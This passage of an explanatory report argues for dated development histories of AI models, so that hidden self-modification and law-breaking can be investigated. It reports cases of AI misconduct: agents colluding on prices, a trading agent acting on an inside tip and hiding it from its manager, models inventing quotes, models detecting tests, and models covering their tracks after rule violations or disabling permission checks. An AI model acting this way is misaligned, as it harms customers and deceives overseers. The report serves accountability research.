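# Keeping a development history of AI models to expose hidden self-modification and law-breaking

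## What a development history is and where the idea comes from

A development history is a dated record of the data an AI model's developers used, the training they ran, how the model's behaviour changed from one version to the next, and who approved each version. The case for keeping one starts from the difficulty of investigating a finished model. A model changes many times during training, and often again after release, and the result is a very long list of numbers that no person can read. If the model then breaks the law, or helps its owner to break it, an investigator who has only the finished model has little way of finding out when the conduct began or whether anyone wanted it.

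Engineers and lawyers call such a system a black box, meaning that its output is visible but nobody can follow the reasons for it. An investigator can use a development history to learn what went into the system and when, though the history does not explain those reasons.

### How a model comes to be

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training sets them: the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In symbols, with θ for the weights and B for the batch,

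θ(next) = θ − η∇L(B; θ)

Here L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step with a new batch each time. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pretrain a "base model" on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months, and refine it in post-training. Next, they combine it with filters, tools and an interface to make a usable system. They then release the system and continue to update it. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, and reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and training strengthens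 whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

For most leading models, the public knows little more than this outline. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give a much fuller account of one family of open models in *Olmo 3*. They published what they call the "model flow" of language models built at the Allen Institute for AI: every stage, checkpoint and dataset, together with the training logs. The larger model has 32 billion weights and took about 56 days to make on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 44 of those days. The team then ran training twice in parallel on 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics and code, merged models, and used test results to choose which checkpoint to continue from.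 About one more day of training let the model handle longer documents.

Post-training took nine days and was messier. The team fine-tuned at four different learning rates in parallel to see which worked best. An unstable cluster slowed the stage that trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and similar trouble delayed the reinforcement learning by at least a day. After the models were public, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

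Even a well-documented model has a branching history. Developers merge some branches and drop others, and the history continues after release. A record that lists only version numbers misses most of this.

Releasing the saved checkpoints also lets people outside the laboratory do research that they could not do with only the final weights. For example, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about twenty intermediate checkpoints from each of several open models, including Olmo, to study when abilities appear during training and in what order.

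### Why the finished weights do not reveal the history

In the formula above, each step adds a small correction to the weights and keeps only the total. You therefore can't recover the steps from the total, just as you can't work out a year of deposits and withdrawals from an account's closing balance.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves a strict version of this for an idealised case. Suppose that every possible log of training on one dataset has a matching log on a second dataset that passes through exactly the same weights, and vice versa. Then training on either dataset can reach exactly the same set of models, so someone holding only the final weights could never tell which dataset the developer used.

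Real datasets seem unlikely to form such pairs. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) examined the published methods for passing off one dataset as another. They found that these methods leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary hardware noise, so a checker can catch them. But the checker in their set-up needs the whole execution trace, which is the sequence of checkpoints with the batch of data used at each step, because the test recomputes steps from it.

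In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well an outsider could approximate a model's training data from its weights alone. They studied a fairly easy version of this problem, in which the outsider has the weights from both before and after fine-tuning. They searched a large body of public text for documents that would move the old weights towards the new ones if the model were trained on them. On a task of sorting news stories into four classes, a model trained on 1,000 documents chosen this way, none of them from the real training set, reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data.

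That result shows that the weights hold information about the kind of task the developers trained for, but they do not identify the documents, since quite different documents can produce a model that does much the same job. The news task was also a favourable one. When the same method had to sort encyclopaedia entries into fourteen classes, it reached 60%, compared with 88% for the real data. The models were also small and had a known starting point, and an investigator of a commercial system may not have that starting point.

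Some of the history is never recorded in the weights. The released Olmo model contains no trace of the learning rates that were tested and rejected. Inspecting the weights also wouldn't reveal whether a developer saw alarming behaviour in one run and quietly released the model from another, or released the alarming model over an employee's objection.

### The Etzionis' proposal

The idea of using AI programs to keep other AI programs within the law goes back at least to 2016, when the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published *Keeping AI Legal*. They argued that auditors, inspectors and police could no longer do this work without help.

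The Etzionis argue from three premises: AI programs make many decisions on their own, beyond their programmers' guidelines; they are opaque, so people cannot follow how they reach a conclusion; and they keep learning after launch. Their recurring example is a self-driving car that learns how often human drivers exceed the speed limit and begins to speed too. That car would have passed a test before sale. They conclude that nobody can certify such a machine once and then release it on the assumption that it will not change.

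They also write that no person can trace how a program reached a decision, because the computer performs a vast number of calculations and the program "maintains no records of these steps."

The Etzionis' premise that a machine changes gradually as it drives needs some adjustment today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers updating a model after release, often by further fine-tuning or by connecting it to new databases. Such an update is much easier to record because it has a date and a person who ordered it. The conclusion about testing still holds, because tests of one version do not cover the next.

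The remark about missing records is also dated. Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an operator can save the full transcript of a task, which is more than the Etzionis had to work with. But the transcript is text the model produced, not a log of the underlying calculation. It also covers a single decision, whereas a development history covers the training that made such decisions likely.

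*Keeping AI Legal* proposes dividing AI into two classes. Operational programs carry out tasks such as driving a car or granting a loan. Oversight programs, which the Etzionis call "AI Guardians", examine the operational ones. An Interrogator would determine whether a program had used private medical information unlawfully, and whether its programmers had intended that. A Monitor in a self-driving car would check whether what the car learned complied with traffic laws. An Auditor would check whether financial software steers customers towards products in which its developers have a stake, and an Inspector would review security programs and investigate break-ins.

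Etzioni and Etzioni claim that such overseers are much less likely than human ones to violate the privacy or intellectual property of those they review, because the overseers have no motives or interests of their own. They also claim that such overseers need only a tiny fraction of the time and money. The article offers no evidence for either claim, and researchers have since begun to test such claims.

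If learning programs are autonomous, opaque and liable to stray, then an overseer that is itself a learning program is too. It could start missing things without any motive, just as a car could start speeding without one. The Etzionis' companion article in Communications of the ACM, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, replies in part that an overseer need not be cleverer than the system it oversees, only capable enough that the system cannot outwit it. The article compares the overseer to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects. This comparison suits the speed limit, where the overseer checks one number against another, but not the Interrogator, which has to decide whether a programmer intended something and has no simple threshold to check.

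The Etzionis write that they "have no new answer" to the question of who guards the guardians. For now, they want both classes of program to have an off-switch and humans to have final control. A follow-up in Issues in Science and Technology, *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, adds that overseers could earn a reputation for reliability, as human auditors do, and that a further layer of programs could oversee the overseers. It concedes that the authors know of no way to build a perfect system.

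The Etzionis never propose a development history. They want an Interrogator to determine whether a bank's discriminatory loan program was following its owner's instruction or had picked up the pattern from data, but they don't explain how. The answer depends on the program's past, and if nobody kept a record of it, the Interrogator has only the finished program to examine, like the human expert it replaces.

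Later writers mostly took up the other half of the idea, monitoring systems in operation. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) classes it as "algorithms watching algorithms" and describes a hypothetical program that measures the bias of a news filter in real time and raises an alarm. *Law Informs Code* (2022) cites it as a proposal for monitoring AI after deployment. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls using AI agents to monitor other agents promising but potentially perilous. The danger is that people will come to rely on the monitored systems, so a failure of the monitor would do wide and lasting damage. AI researchers now study such monitoring as "scalable oversight".

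### What a record can cover

A record of an AI system can mean three different things, as the example of the speeding car shows. A record of how the model was made would show that the developers fine-tuned it in May on a set of recordings of human drivers, and who chose that set. A record of how its behaviour changed would show that the June version exceeds the speed limit on test roads where the April version did not. A record of what it did in use would show that a particular car was driving too fast one evening.

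A court deciding about the accident needs the log from the car. But an investigator can't tell from that log why the whole fleet began to speed in June, and has to match the change in behaviour to a change in training. A development history consists of records of how a model was made and how its behaviour changed, with logs of use as supporting evidence. These logs often provide the first sign that something has changed, and they become part of how the next version is made whenever a developer trains it on them.

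### Three senses of self-modification

The Etzionis' car changes itself, and "self-modification" is a natural word for that. The word now covers three processes, which leave different traces.

A system may change its own weights, for example by learning while in use without a developer starting each update. Comparing checkpoints will reveal these changes if someone saves checkpoints while the system is in use.

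A system may also change its own code. An AI agent consists of a model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model memory, tools and a way of planning. An agent with permission to edit files could rewrite parts of its scaffolding and behave quite differently afterwards, even with its weights unchanged. A history that tracks only weights would not record this change.

Finally, a system may do the research that produces its successor. The existing model need not change, but it matters who wrote the training code, chose the data and designed the rewards for the next one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have already built agents for research and software engineering. Distillation is a milder and common form of influence. Developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the teacher's history becomes part of the student's.

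### Who might be hiding something

Either the owner or the model can keep unlawful conduct hidden, and a safeguard against one may be useless against the other.

Like companies in other industries, a model's owner can withhold documents, delete them, or produce false ones, such as a claim that it trained the model only on data it had the right to use. It can also have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, whom the Etzionis cite in Communications of the ACM, distinguishes this deliberate secrecy from two other sources of opacity, the public's lack of technical knowledge and the scale of systems that even their programmers cannot follow. A court order can end deliberate secrecy but cannot solve the problem of scale.

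Here, a model hides something when it behaves differently under examination than it does at work, whether or not it intends to deceive. The Etzionis, in Issues in Science and Technology, hold that machines have "no goals or motivations of their own", and they treat operational programs as things that may stray, but hardly ever as things that may mislead an examiner. Since then, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. An honest company could therefore keep a careful record of test results and still end up with a false picture of its model.

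To protect against the owner, a development history needs records that the owner cannot secretly change and that outsiders can check. It also needs evidence that doesn't rely on the model's own answers, to protect against the model. Both problems arise when an owner blames the model by claiming that "the program learned it by itself." The claim may be true, but if it is false, an investigator will struggle to show that without checkpoints and dated training data.

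## How unlawful conduct can stay hidden in a model

An owner who blames the model may be right, so a development history has to be able to clear people as well as catch them. It has to cover models that learn an unlawful rule nobody wrote, and models that break the law while pursuing a goal and then misreport what they did. It also has to cover owners who build in unlawful behaviour or knowingly leave it there, and owners who conceal a change because reporting it would trigger a review. Most of the experiments concern models, while what we know about owners comes mainly from an older scandal and from theory.

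### Rules that nobody wrote

Etzioni and Etzioni imagine a bank facing a lawsuit for rejecting a disproportionate share of African American loan applicants. The bank replies that a program has made these decisions for three years, and that the bank chose it on the condition that the program not use race or any proxy for it, such as zip code. But the plaintiffs point to black applicants the bank rejected even though their credit scores were equal to or better than those of white applicants it accepted.

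Training strengthens whatever helps a lending program predict who will repay. If the developers delete race and zip code from the data, the program may still have the applicant's school, employer and shopping habits, which together can predict a neighbourhood fairly well. If repayment in the old data varied by neighbourhood, using this combination will reduce errors, so training will push the program to use it. No line of code mentions race, and probably no single weight represents it.

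An investigator can detect the disparity by comparing applicants with similar credit records. To find its source, which is harder, the investigator needs the training data, the variables the developers considered and dropped, and ideally an earlier version of the program without the disparity.

The bank is hypothetical. Pricing offers better evidence, because economists can calculate what competing firms would charge and compare that with the prices that programs set. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for two rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each model saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The models could communicate only through their prices. They were told to maximize long-run profit, and their instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation.

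Write p₁ and p₂ for the two prices and v(p) = e^((2 − p)/0.25) for the appeal of a product at price p. In the simulated market, the first firm then sells

q₁ = 100 · v(p₁) / (v(p₁) + v(p₂) + 1)

units and earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁, since each unit costs 1 to make. If neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, both charge 1.47 and earn about 22 per round. Economists call this the Nash equilibrium, and it serves as the competitive benchmark. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. Separate firms have trouble holding that price because undercutting pays: by the formula above, a firm that drops to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41, and the rival's profit falls to about 17.

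Fish and colleagues ran the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4, 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. One set included the point that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. The other included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and it led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopolist's. In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment using the second set of instructions with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

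The agents' notes suggest part of the reason. A few mention price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such notes affected prices, the team rewound runs to an earlier round, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent continue. The agents then set substantially higher prices.

A merchant could therefore end up with cartel-like prices without wanting them. Fish and colleagues point out that a cautious merchant might even ask the model whether it would collude. When they asked GPT-4, it answered that it would not.

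The resulting prices may not be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors, and courts have generally not found an agreement when firms merely watch each other and keep prices high. This "tacit price-fixing" may harm customers as much as a cartel does while falling outside the offence. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the agents could communicate other than through prices, and who chose their instructions after seeing what the alternatives would earn.

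Saving the agents' reasoning helps expose unlawful conduct, but it isn't enough. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers, and measured separately how well each model's written reasoning matched its way of setting prices and its intent. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but gave an unfaithful account of how it reached its prices. The model with the most faithful account of its pricing also kept prices above the competitive level. An overseer who looks only for reasoning that contradicts behaviour would miss that model, because its reasoning described its behaviour reasonably well.

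The effect may be weaker in real markets, which are messier than this one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises the existing studies for usually pitting identical or nearly identical agents against each other. In its model, high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the impatient one has more to gain from undercutting now. Fish and colleagues did give their two agents different instructions. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent that had charged the most against a copy of itself charged less against an opponent with different instructions.

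Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations and found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted such software, as we would expect if the software weakened competition. This lends some support to the simulations, but it does not show how often language models would behave this way.

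### Breaking a rule and misreporting it

Nobody had told the pricing agents that high prices were forbidden, so they had no reason to report their pricing as a violation. Other experiments give a model a rule, a reason to break it, and someone to report to.

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known set-up. GPT-4 played a trading agent at an invented firm. The agent was under pressure to perform and received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. Trading on such a tip is insider trading, and the agent had been told that management disapproved of it. GPT-4 traded anyway and, without being told to lie, left the tip out of its report to its manager.

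The same pattern appears in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reprints a transcript from the same setting in which the model recommends the trade in its private reasoning "while minimizing the risk of detection." In its report, the model cites further market analysis, and when Amy follows up, it attributes the profit to luck. One transcript doesn't show how often this happens, but without the private reasoning, an investigator would have only the report and the answer to Amy, which make the trade look like a good guess.

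Researchers disagree about what such a transcript proves about the model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program will trade and deny it. This will look just like deceit, although nothing in the program selects the lie because it misleads anyone.

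Language models also choose words partly at random. A model scores each possible next word, and the software then draws one, so it can draw an answer that the model scored lower. Shkolnikov tested this with simple factual questions on two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Where the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one in five drawn answers was false, even when the model had scored the true answer higher.

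He then rebuilt the WhiteStone scenario and varied whether Amy already knew about the tip. If a model denies the tip for reasons unrelated to misleading her, her knowledge should make no difference. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she did not know. This is better evidence of deception than a false report alone, but it depends heavily on how the questions are worded. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, and 8 points and 1 point with negatively worded ones.

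Shkolnikov also compared a prompt that gave the agent a motive to conceal with one that spelled out how to do it. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. He concludes that a model that favours misleading answers need not have a deceptive aim of its own, since the aim may come from the prompt or from training data.

This is still a concern, because a client who loses money to a false report is harmed just as much when the lie came from the prompt. The source of the lie matters a good deal for deciding who is responsible, but nobody can identify it from a transcript alone. Shkolnikov could identify it because he had the weights and could rerun the same situation with one fact changed. An investigator could do the same with a saved checkpoint and the original prompt.

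Other tests give models a whole business to run. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models manage simulated vending machines, sometimes in competition with each other. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a set of internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8. The comparison is weak because there were so few runs. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten.

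In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation." Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price-fixing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" and offer "plausible deniability." Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that whether the model will commit an offence depends more on how easily others could detect it than on how much harm it would do, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

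A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, behaved similarly. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. It also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents. A model's ability to identify the relevant law is therefore weak evidence that it will obey it.

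### From simulations to real use

All these models were in invented situations, and some of their text suggests that this affected their behaviour. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated, and Andon Labs thinks much of its rationalising came from this awareness. A model that breaks rules because nobody real will suffer might behave better in real use, or it might behave worse, since there is separate evidence that models behave better when they appear to be under test.

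The main evidence from actual use comes from developers' monitoring of their own models. They publish it in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. The passage "Covering its tracks after rule violations" in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, from April 2026, reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes one case in which the model gave itself permission to edit something it should not have been able to edit, then covered this up and described the clean-up as harmless tidying.

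Discussing these events in its risk report on the same model, Anthropic acknowledges "active obfuscation in rare cases with previous versions" and a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but does not believe the model has dangerous goals of its own. In September 2026, Anthropic reported similar findings for Mythos 5.1. Monitoring had caught the model working around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very occasionally starting helper agents with their permission checks switched off. The model did these things in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and did them to complete the user's task. The company found no long-running strategic deception.

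These percentages and Andon's 9 runs in 12 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the simulations exaggerate. Andon put every run in a situation where collusion might be profitable, whereas Anthropic averaged over ordinary work in which the model mostly had nothing to gain by breaking a rule. Even so, a rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly 100 events per million completions, and a company can count only the events its monitoring catches.

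The system cards therefore show that concealment happens outside invented scenarios, but not how often it would happen when models have an incentive for it. They also concern a company's own restrictions, not laws. AI agents have also broken rules with real victims, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but one event doesn't give a rate either.

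Anthropic saw the cover-ups in earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Someone who examined only the released model, without its development history, might find no sign of them. That person would have no reason to ask what the developers had changed, or whether the changes had removed the behaviour or only made it rarer.

### Behaviour that the owner built in

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of machines built to hide illegality. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an official emissions test from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emission controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty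 to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

This was ordinary code, which helped investigators once they knew to look. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) extracted the engine software and found the conditions it used to detect a test. Someone had to write those conditions, and others had to approve and install them, which leaves drafts, emails and engineers who can testify.

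A trained model could behave in the same way without containing any such passage, because its owner could produce the behaviour by choosing the training examples. Shkolnikov mentions two lines of research in which scientists did this deliberately. In AuditBench, they fine-tuned hidden behaviours into models. In the "sleeper agent" experiments, they trained deceptive behaviour that survived later safety training. The training examples are then the nearest equivalent of Volkswagen's source code, and if the owner deletes them, an investigator loses the best evidence of what the training was for.

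An owner can also get an unlawful result without asking for it. A manager could try both sets of instructions from the pricing experiment and adopt the one that earned more, without ever thinking about competitors. The company would have chosen near-monopoly prices, but no document would contain an order to collude. Developers make similar choices when they pick one checkpoint over another based on a test score.

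This is why it is hard to tell whether a company built unlawful conduct into a model or tolerated it. Volkswagen's engineers had to know what their software was for, but a manager who chooses versions by profit may not know why one does well, or may prefer not to find out. To tell the difference, an investigator needs the versions the company rejected, the test results and complaints that reached the people in charge, and the dates they arrived. If a compliance officer reported in March that the program was matching a rival's prices and the company kept it running until October, it matters much less who first taught it to do so.

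### Changes that go unreported

Part of Volkswagen's offence was failing to disclose software that weakened its cars' emission controls. American rules required carmakers to disclose such software when they applied to certify a car model. An AI owner can be in a similar position after an ordinary update, even if they had no unlawful purpose at the start.

Banks and other firms that follow model risk management rules must have a model independently validated before they use it. These rules assume that the model stays the same afterwards. In *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, Nagaraj (2026) considers models that keep updating their own weights while in use. Nagaraj argues that if a firm has to halt such a model for a new validation whenever it reports a material change, the firm has a reason not to report the change.

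A firm that cares only about money will hide the change if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is less than the business it would lose to a review. If a review would cost $2 million in lost business and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter the firm. A record that outsiders can check raises the chance of getting caught, and a faster review reduces the lost business.

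But a checker may never be certain to detect a change to a model. Nagaraj proves that however small a difference in behaviour a checker can detect, every sufficiently small change to the model's weights will escape notice. A slight change in the weights shifts the model's answers only slightly, so a small enough change keeps them within the checker's margin of error. Nagaraj concludes that remote measurements can make periodic inspection of the model itself less necessary but can't replace it.

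Nagaraj does not calculate how large the undetectable region is, so we don't know whether a commercially or legally significant change would fit inside it. The paper relies on proofs and simulations and includes no real case of a firm hiding an update, though the Volkswagen case makes the incentive to hide one plausible.

### Intent, knowledge and liability

Even if an investigator can establish what a model did, liability often also depends on what somebody intended or knew. In the United States, insider trading generally requires an intent to deceive or something close to it, and a cartel requires an agreement. Intent also matters more generally because, as Etzioni and Etzioni point out, the law punishes deliberate offences much more harshly than unintended ones.

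The case they cite in support partly undercuts their argument. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer's hiring and promotion requirements could be unlawful because of their effect on black workers, even if the employer didn't mean to discriminate. Under a rule like that, the plaintiffs need to prove a disparity and the employer then has to justify the practice, so the plaintiffs can win without knowing why the program did what it did.

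For offences that do require intent, Yavar Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that the usual legal tests fail when the AI is opaque. Courts normally infer what people intended from what they did and what they could foresee. If a trading program manipulates a market in a way its owner could neither predict nor reconstruct, the owner seems to lack intent, and the program isn't a person who can have it. Causation is also hard to establish, because the law commonly limits responsibility to harms that someone could reasonably foresee.

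Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. An owner who runs a transparent system under close supervision would face the ordinary legal tests. The more autonomous and opaque the system, the more readily a court could hold its owner liable without proof of intent, for example because deploying it at all was negligent.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue that the law need not look for intentions inside the machine. It can hold the people who build and use AI to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, or make them strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even if they were careful. On this view, a model's opacity is much less of an obstacle, just as a court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without understanding the dog's motives.

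Bathaee worries that general strict liability would discourage smaller firms, which can't absorb the cost of unforeseeable harm. Strict liability also works well when someone has suffered a visible loss, but less well when an act is wrong because of the reason behind it. The same share purchase can be lawful if it rests on public analysis and criminal if it rests on a tip, so somebody still has to find out why it was made. Even a negligence claim requires evidence about what the developers tested and what warnings they had.

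In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers act earlier, by designing AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the person they work for orders it. They warn against "AI henchmen" that would obey such orders. They suggest that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without treating them as legal persons. They are especially concerned about agents that work for governments.

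This would give monitors a clearer standard to check against and take away the owner's excuse that the agent merely followed instructions. A record would still be necessary. Fable 5 described price-fixing as illegal and then considered it, so an agent's stated respect for the law is poor evidence that its developers succeeded in making it law-abiding. Designing an agent to obey the law also wouldn't help much with the lending program, which has no instruction to refuse and no view about race to report.

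Prosecutors seem unwilling to accept a model's opacity as a defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He added that a company can't claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

That is a sensible position, but rules that depend on knowledge also give companies a reason not to keep records. A careful development history is evidence of what a company knew and when, and some of that evidence may be used against it. Without such a history, the company can more easily plead ignorance. As long as record-keeping is voluntary, the owners with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid it.

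## What to record and what the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act and several American laws now require some developers to document certain models, and regulators of medical devices and cars have their own rules for products that change after approval. None of these rules requires a full development history. This section first describes what a full history would contain, then what the rules leave out.

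### The record, stage by stage

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for an "audit trail", which is a development history with some logs of use attached. It lists dated events, each with the name of the person or program responsible and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment involved. An investigator can therefore retrieve every recorded event for one model between two dates.

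In one example, an invented bank fine-tunes another company's model to answer customers' mortgage questions. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters consider unsuitable. The bank has to find out which version gave the advice, how its engineers had configured it, and who approved it. Many companies would have to piece this together from training logs, configuration files and emails.

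The history starts with the data. For each source, the developer records where the material came from, how they collected it, what the licence allows and what they filtered out, then gives the finished dataset a version number. These entries let an investigator find out what the model could have learned from and whether the developer had the right to use it. For the lending program in the Etzionis' example, they would also show whether anyone removed zip codes and which other variables stayed in. The developer has to make these entries while collecting and preparing the data. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a supplier can change how it cleans its data without telling anyone, and the change will enter the next dataset unnoticed unless somebody recorded the source's state on the day of collection.

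The next item to record is the training configuration, which includes the code version, the learning rate, the batch size and anything else needed to repeat the run. An investigator can use it to see how the developer got from the data to the model. A company that starts from someone else's model, as the bank did, also records exactly which version it took, where it got it and what restrictions came with it.

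Checkpoints help investigators find out when a behaviour began, which matters in almost any investigation. They can run the same test on each checkpoint and see where the answers change. At a minimum, Ojewale and colleagues want the training history of every checkpoint that a developer releases. That minimum is too low for some of the cases in the previous section. If a manager chose the more profitable of two pricing agents, the rejected agent is part of the evidence, and investigators could learn much more from its weights than from a log entry recording that it existed.

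Human feedback is easy to overlook. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which they would prefer. The reward model then scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Suppose the bank had told its raters to favour answers that led to a mortgage application. The assistant could then learn to push unsuitable mortgages, even though nobody had written a rule telling it to. To find out who or what caused this, an investigator needs the comparisons, the reward model and a list of the training runs that used it. Cesarano and Monperrus add that the history should also include the raters' instructions, who the raters were and how the developer settled disagreements, because the recorded preferences depend on all three.

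Evaluation entries show what the company knew when it released the model. They need to include what each test covered as well as the score, because a good result on questions about fixed-rate mortgages reveals little about how the assistant handles customers with irregular incomes.

Ojewale and colleagues also treat decisions as separate events. An approval gives permission, for example to use a dataset or release a version. A waiver allows an exception to the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that something is true, such as that the company holds a licence for its data. Each entry names the person who made the decision and gives their reasons, any conditions, and the documents they relied on. Engineering tools such as MLflow already log settings and scores in detail, but they often omit who approved a change and why. These decision records may be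 the most valuable part of the history for deciding whether a company tolerated unlawful conduct. For example, a court could learn more from a waiver that postponed a discrimination test until after launch than from the training data.

For deployment, the history must show what was running when a harm occurred. The same weights can behave quite differently when the instructions, the database they search or the output filter changes, so the operator records all of these, along with who had the authority to change them and which customers had access.

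The record should also link each later update to the reason for it, a new evaluation, a new approval and the version it replaced. It should link each complaint to the person who handled it and what they decided. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its operators rebuild the search index, tighten a filter and edit the instructions, all without changing the model's weights. Unless the operators recorded which versions of these parts produced each answer, they will struggle to tell which change was responsible.

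An operator can't record a change that its supplier doesn't disclose, so the bank's history could be incomplete even if it records all of its own changes. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, while customers had no public changelog and couldn't go back to the earlier version.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If rejections of black applicants rose the week after an update, the update is an obvious possible cause, but somebody still has to test the versions before and after it to find out.

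### What the open-source version does

Ojewale and colleagues also released a small Python library that implements part of the scheme. A developer who fine-tunes a model with Hugging Face's standard training software adds a few lines to the training script. The library then writes an entry when the run starts and ends, after each pass through the data, at each evaluation, and whenever the software saves a checkpoint. These entries contain the main settings and the latest scores. Another function records each dataset's origin and size, with a summary of its preprocessing.

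Once the model is in use, another component logs the time each response takes and a hash of every request and response. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a text, so the log does not have to contain the conversation itself. Managers and compliance staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations by answering prompts in a separate program, without touching the code.

Everything goes into one file as a hash chain. If eₙ is the content of entry n and H is the function that computes fingerprints, then the fingerprint of that entry is

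hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used in the next entry. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

The library is free, and its designers describe the overhead as modest, which is plausible because writing a few lines of text takes almost no time compared with a pass through the training data. But they did not measure the computing time or the hours that staff would spend entering reasons for their decisions. The library also has no encryption or access controls, and its ready-made entries are designed for fine-tuning and use, not for pretraining a large model. It shows that the basic idea works on ordinary software, but a leading developer would have to build much more.

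### Why a document written at release is not enough

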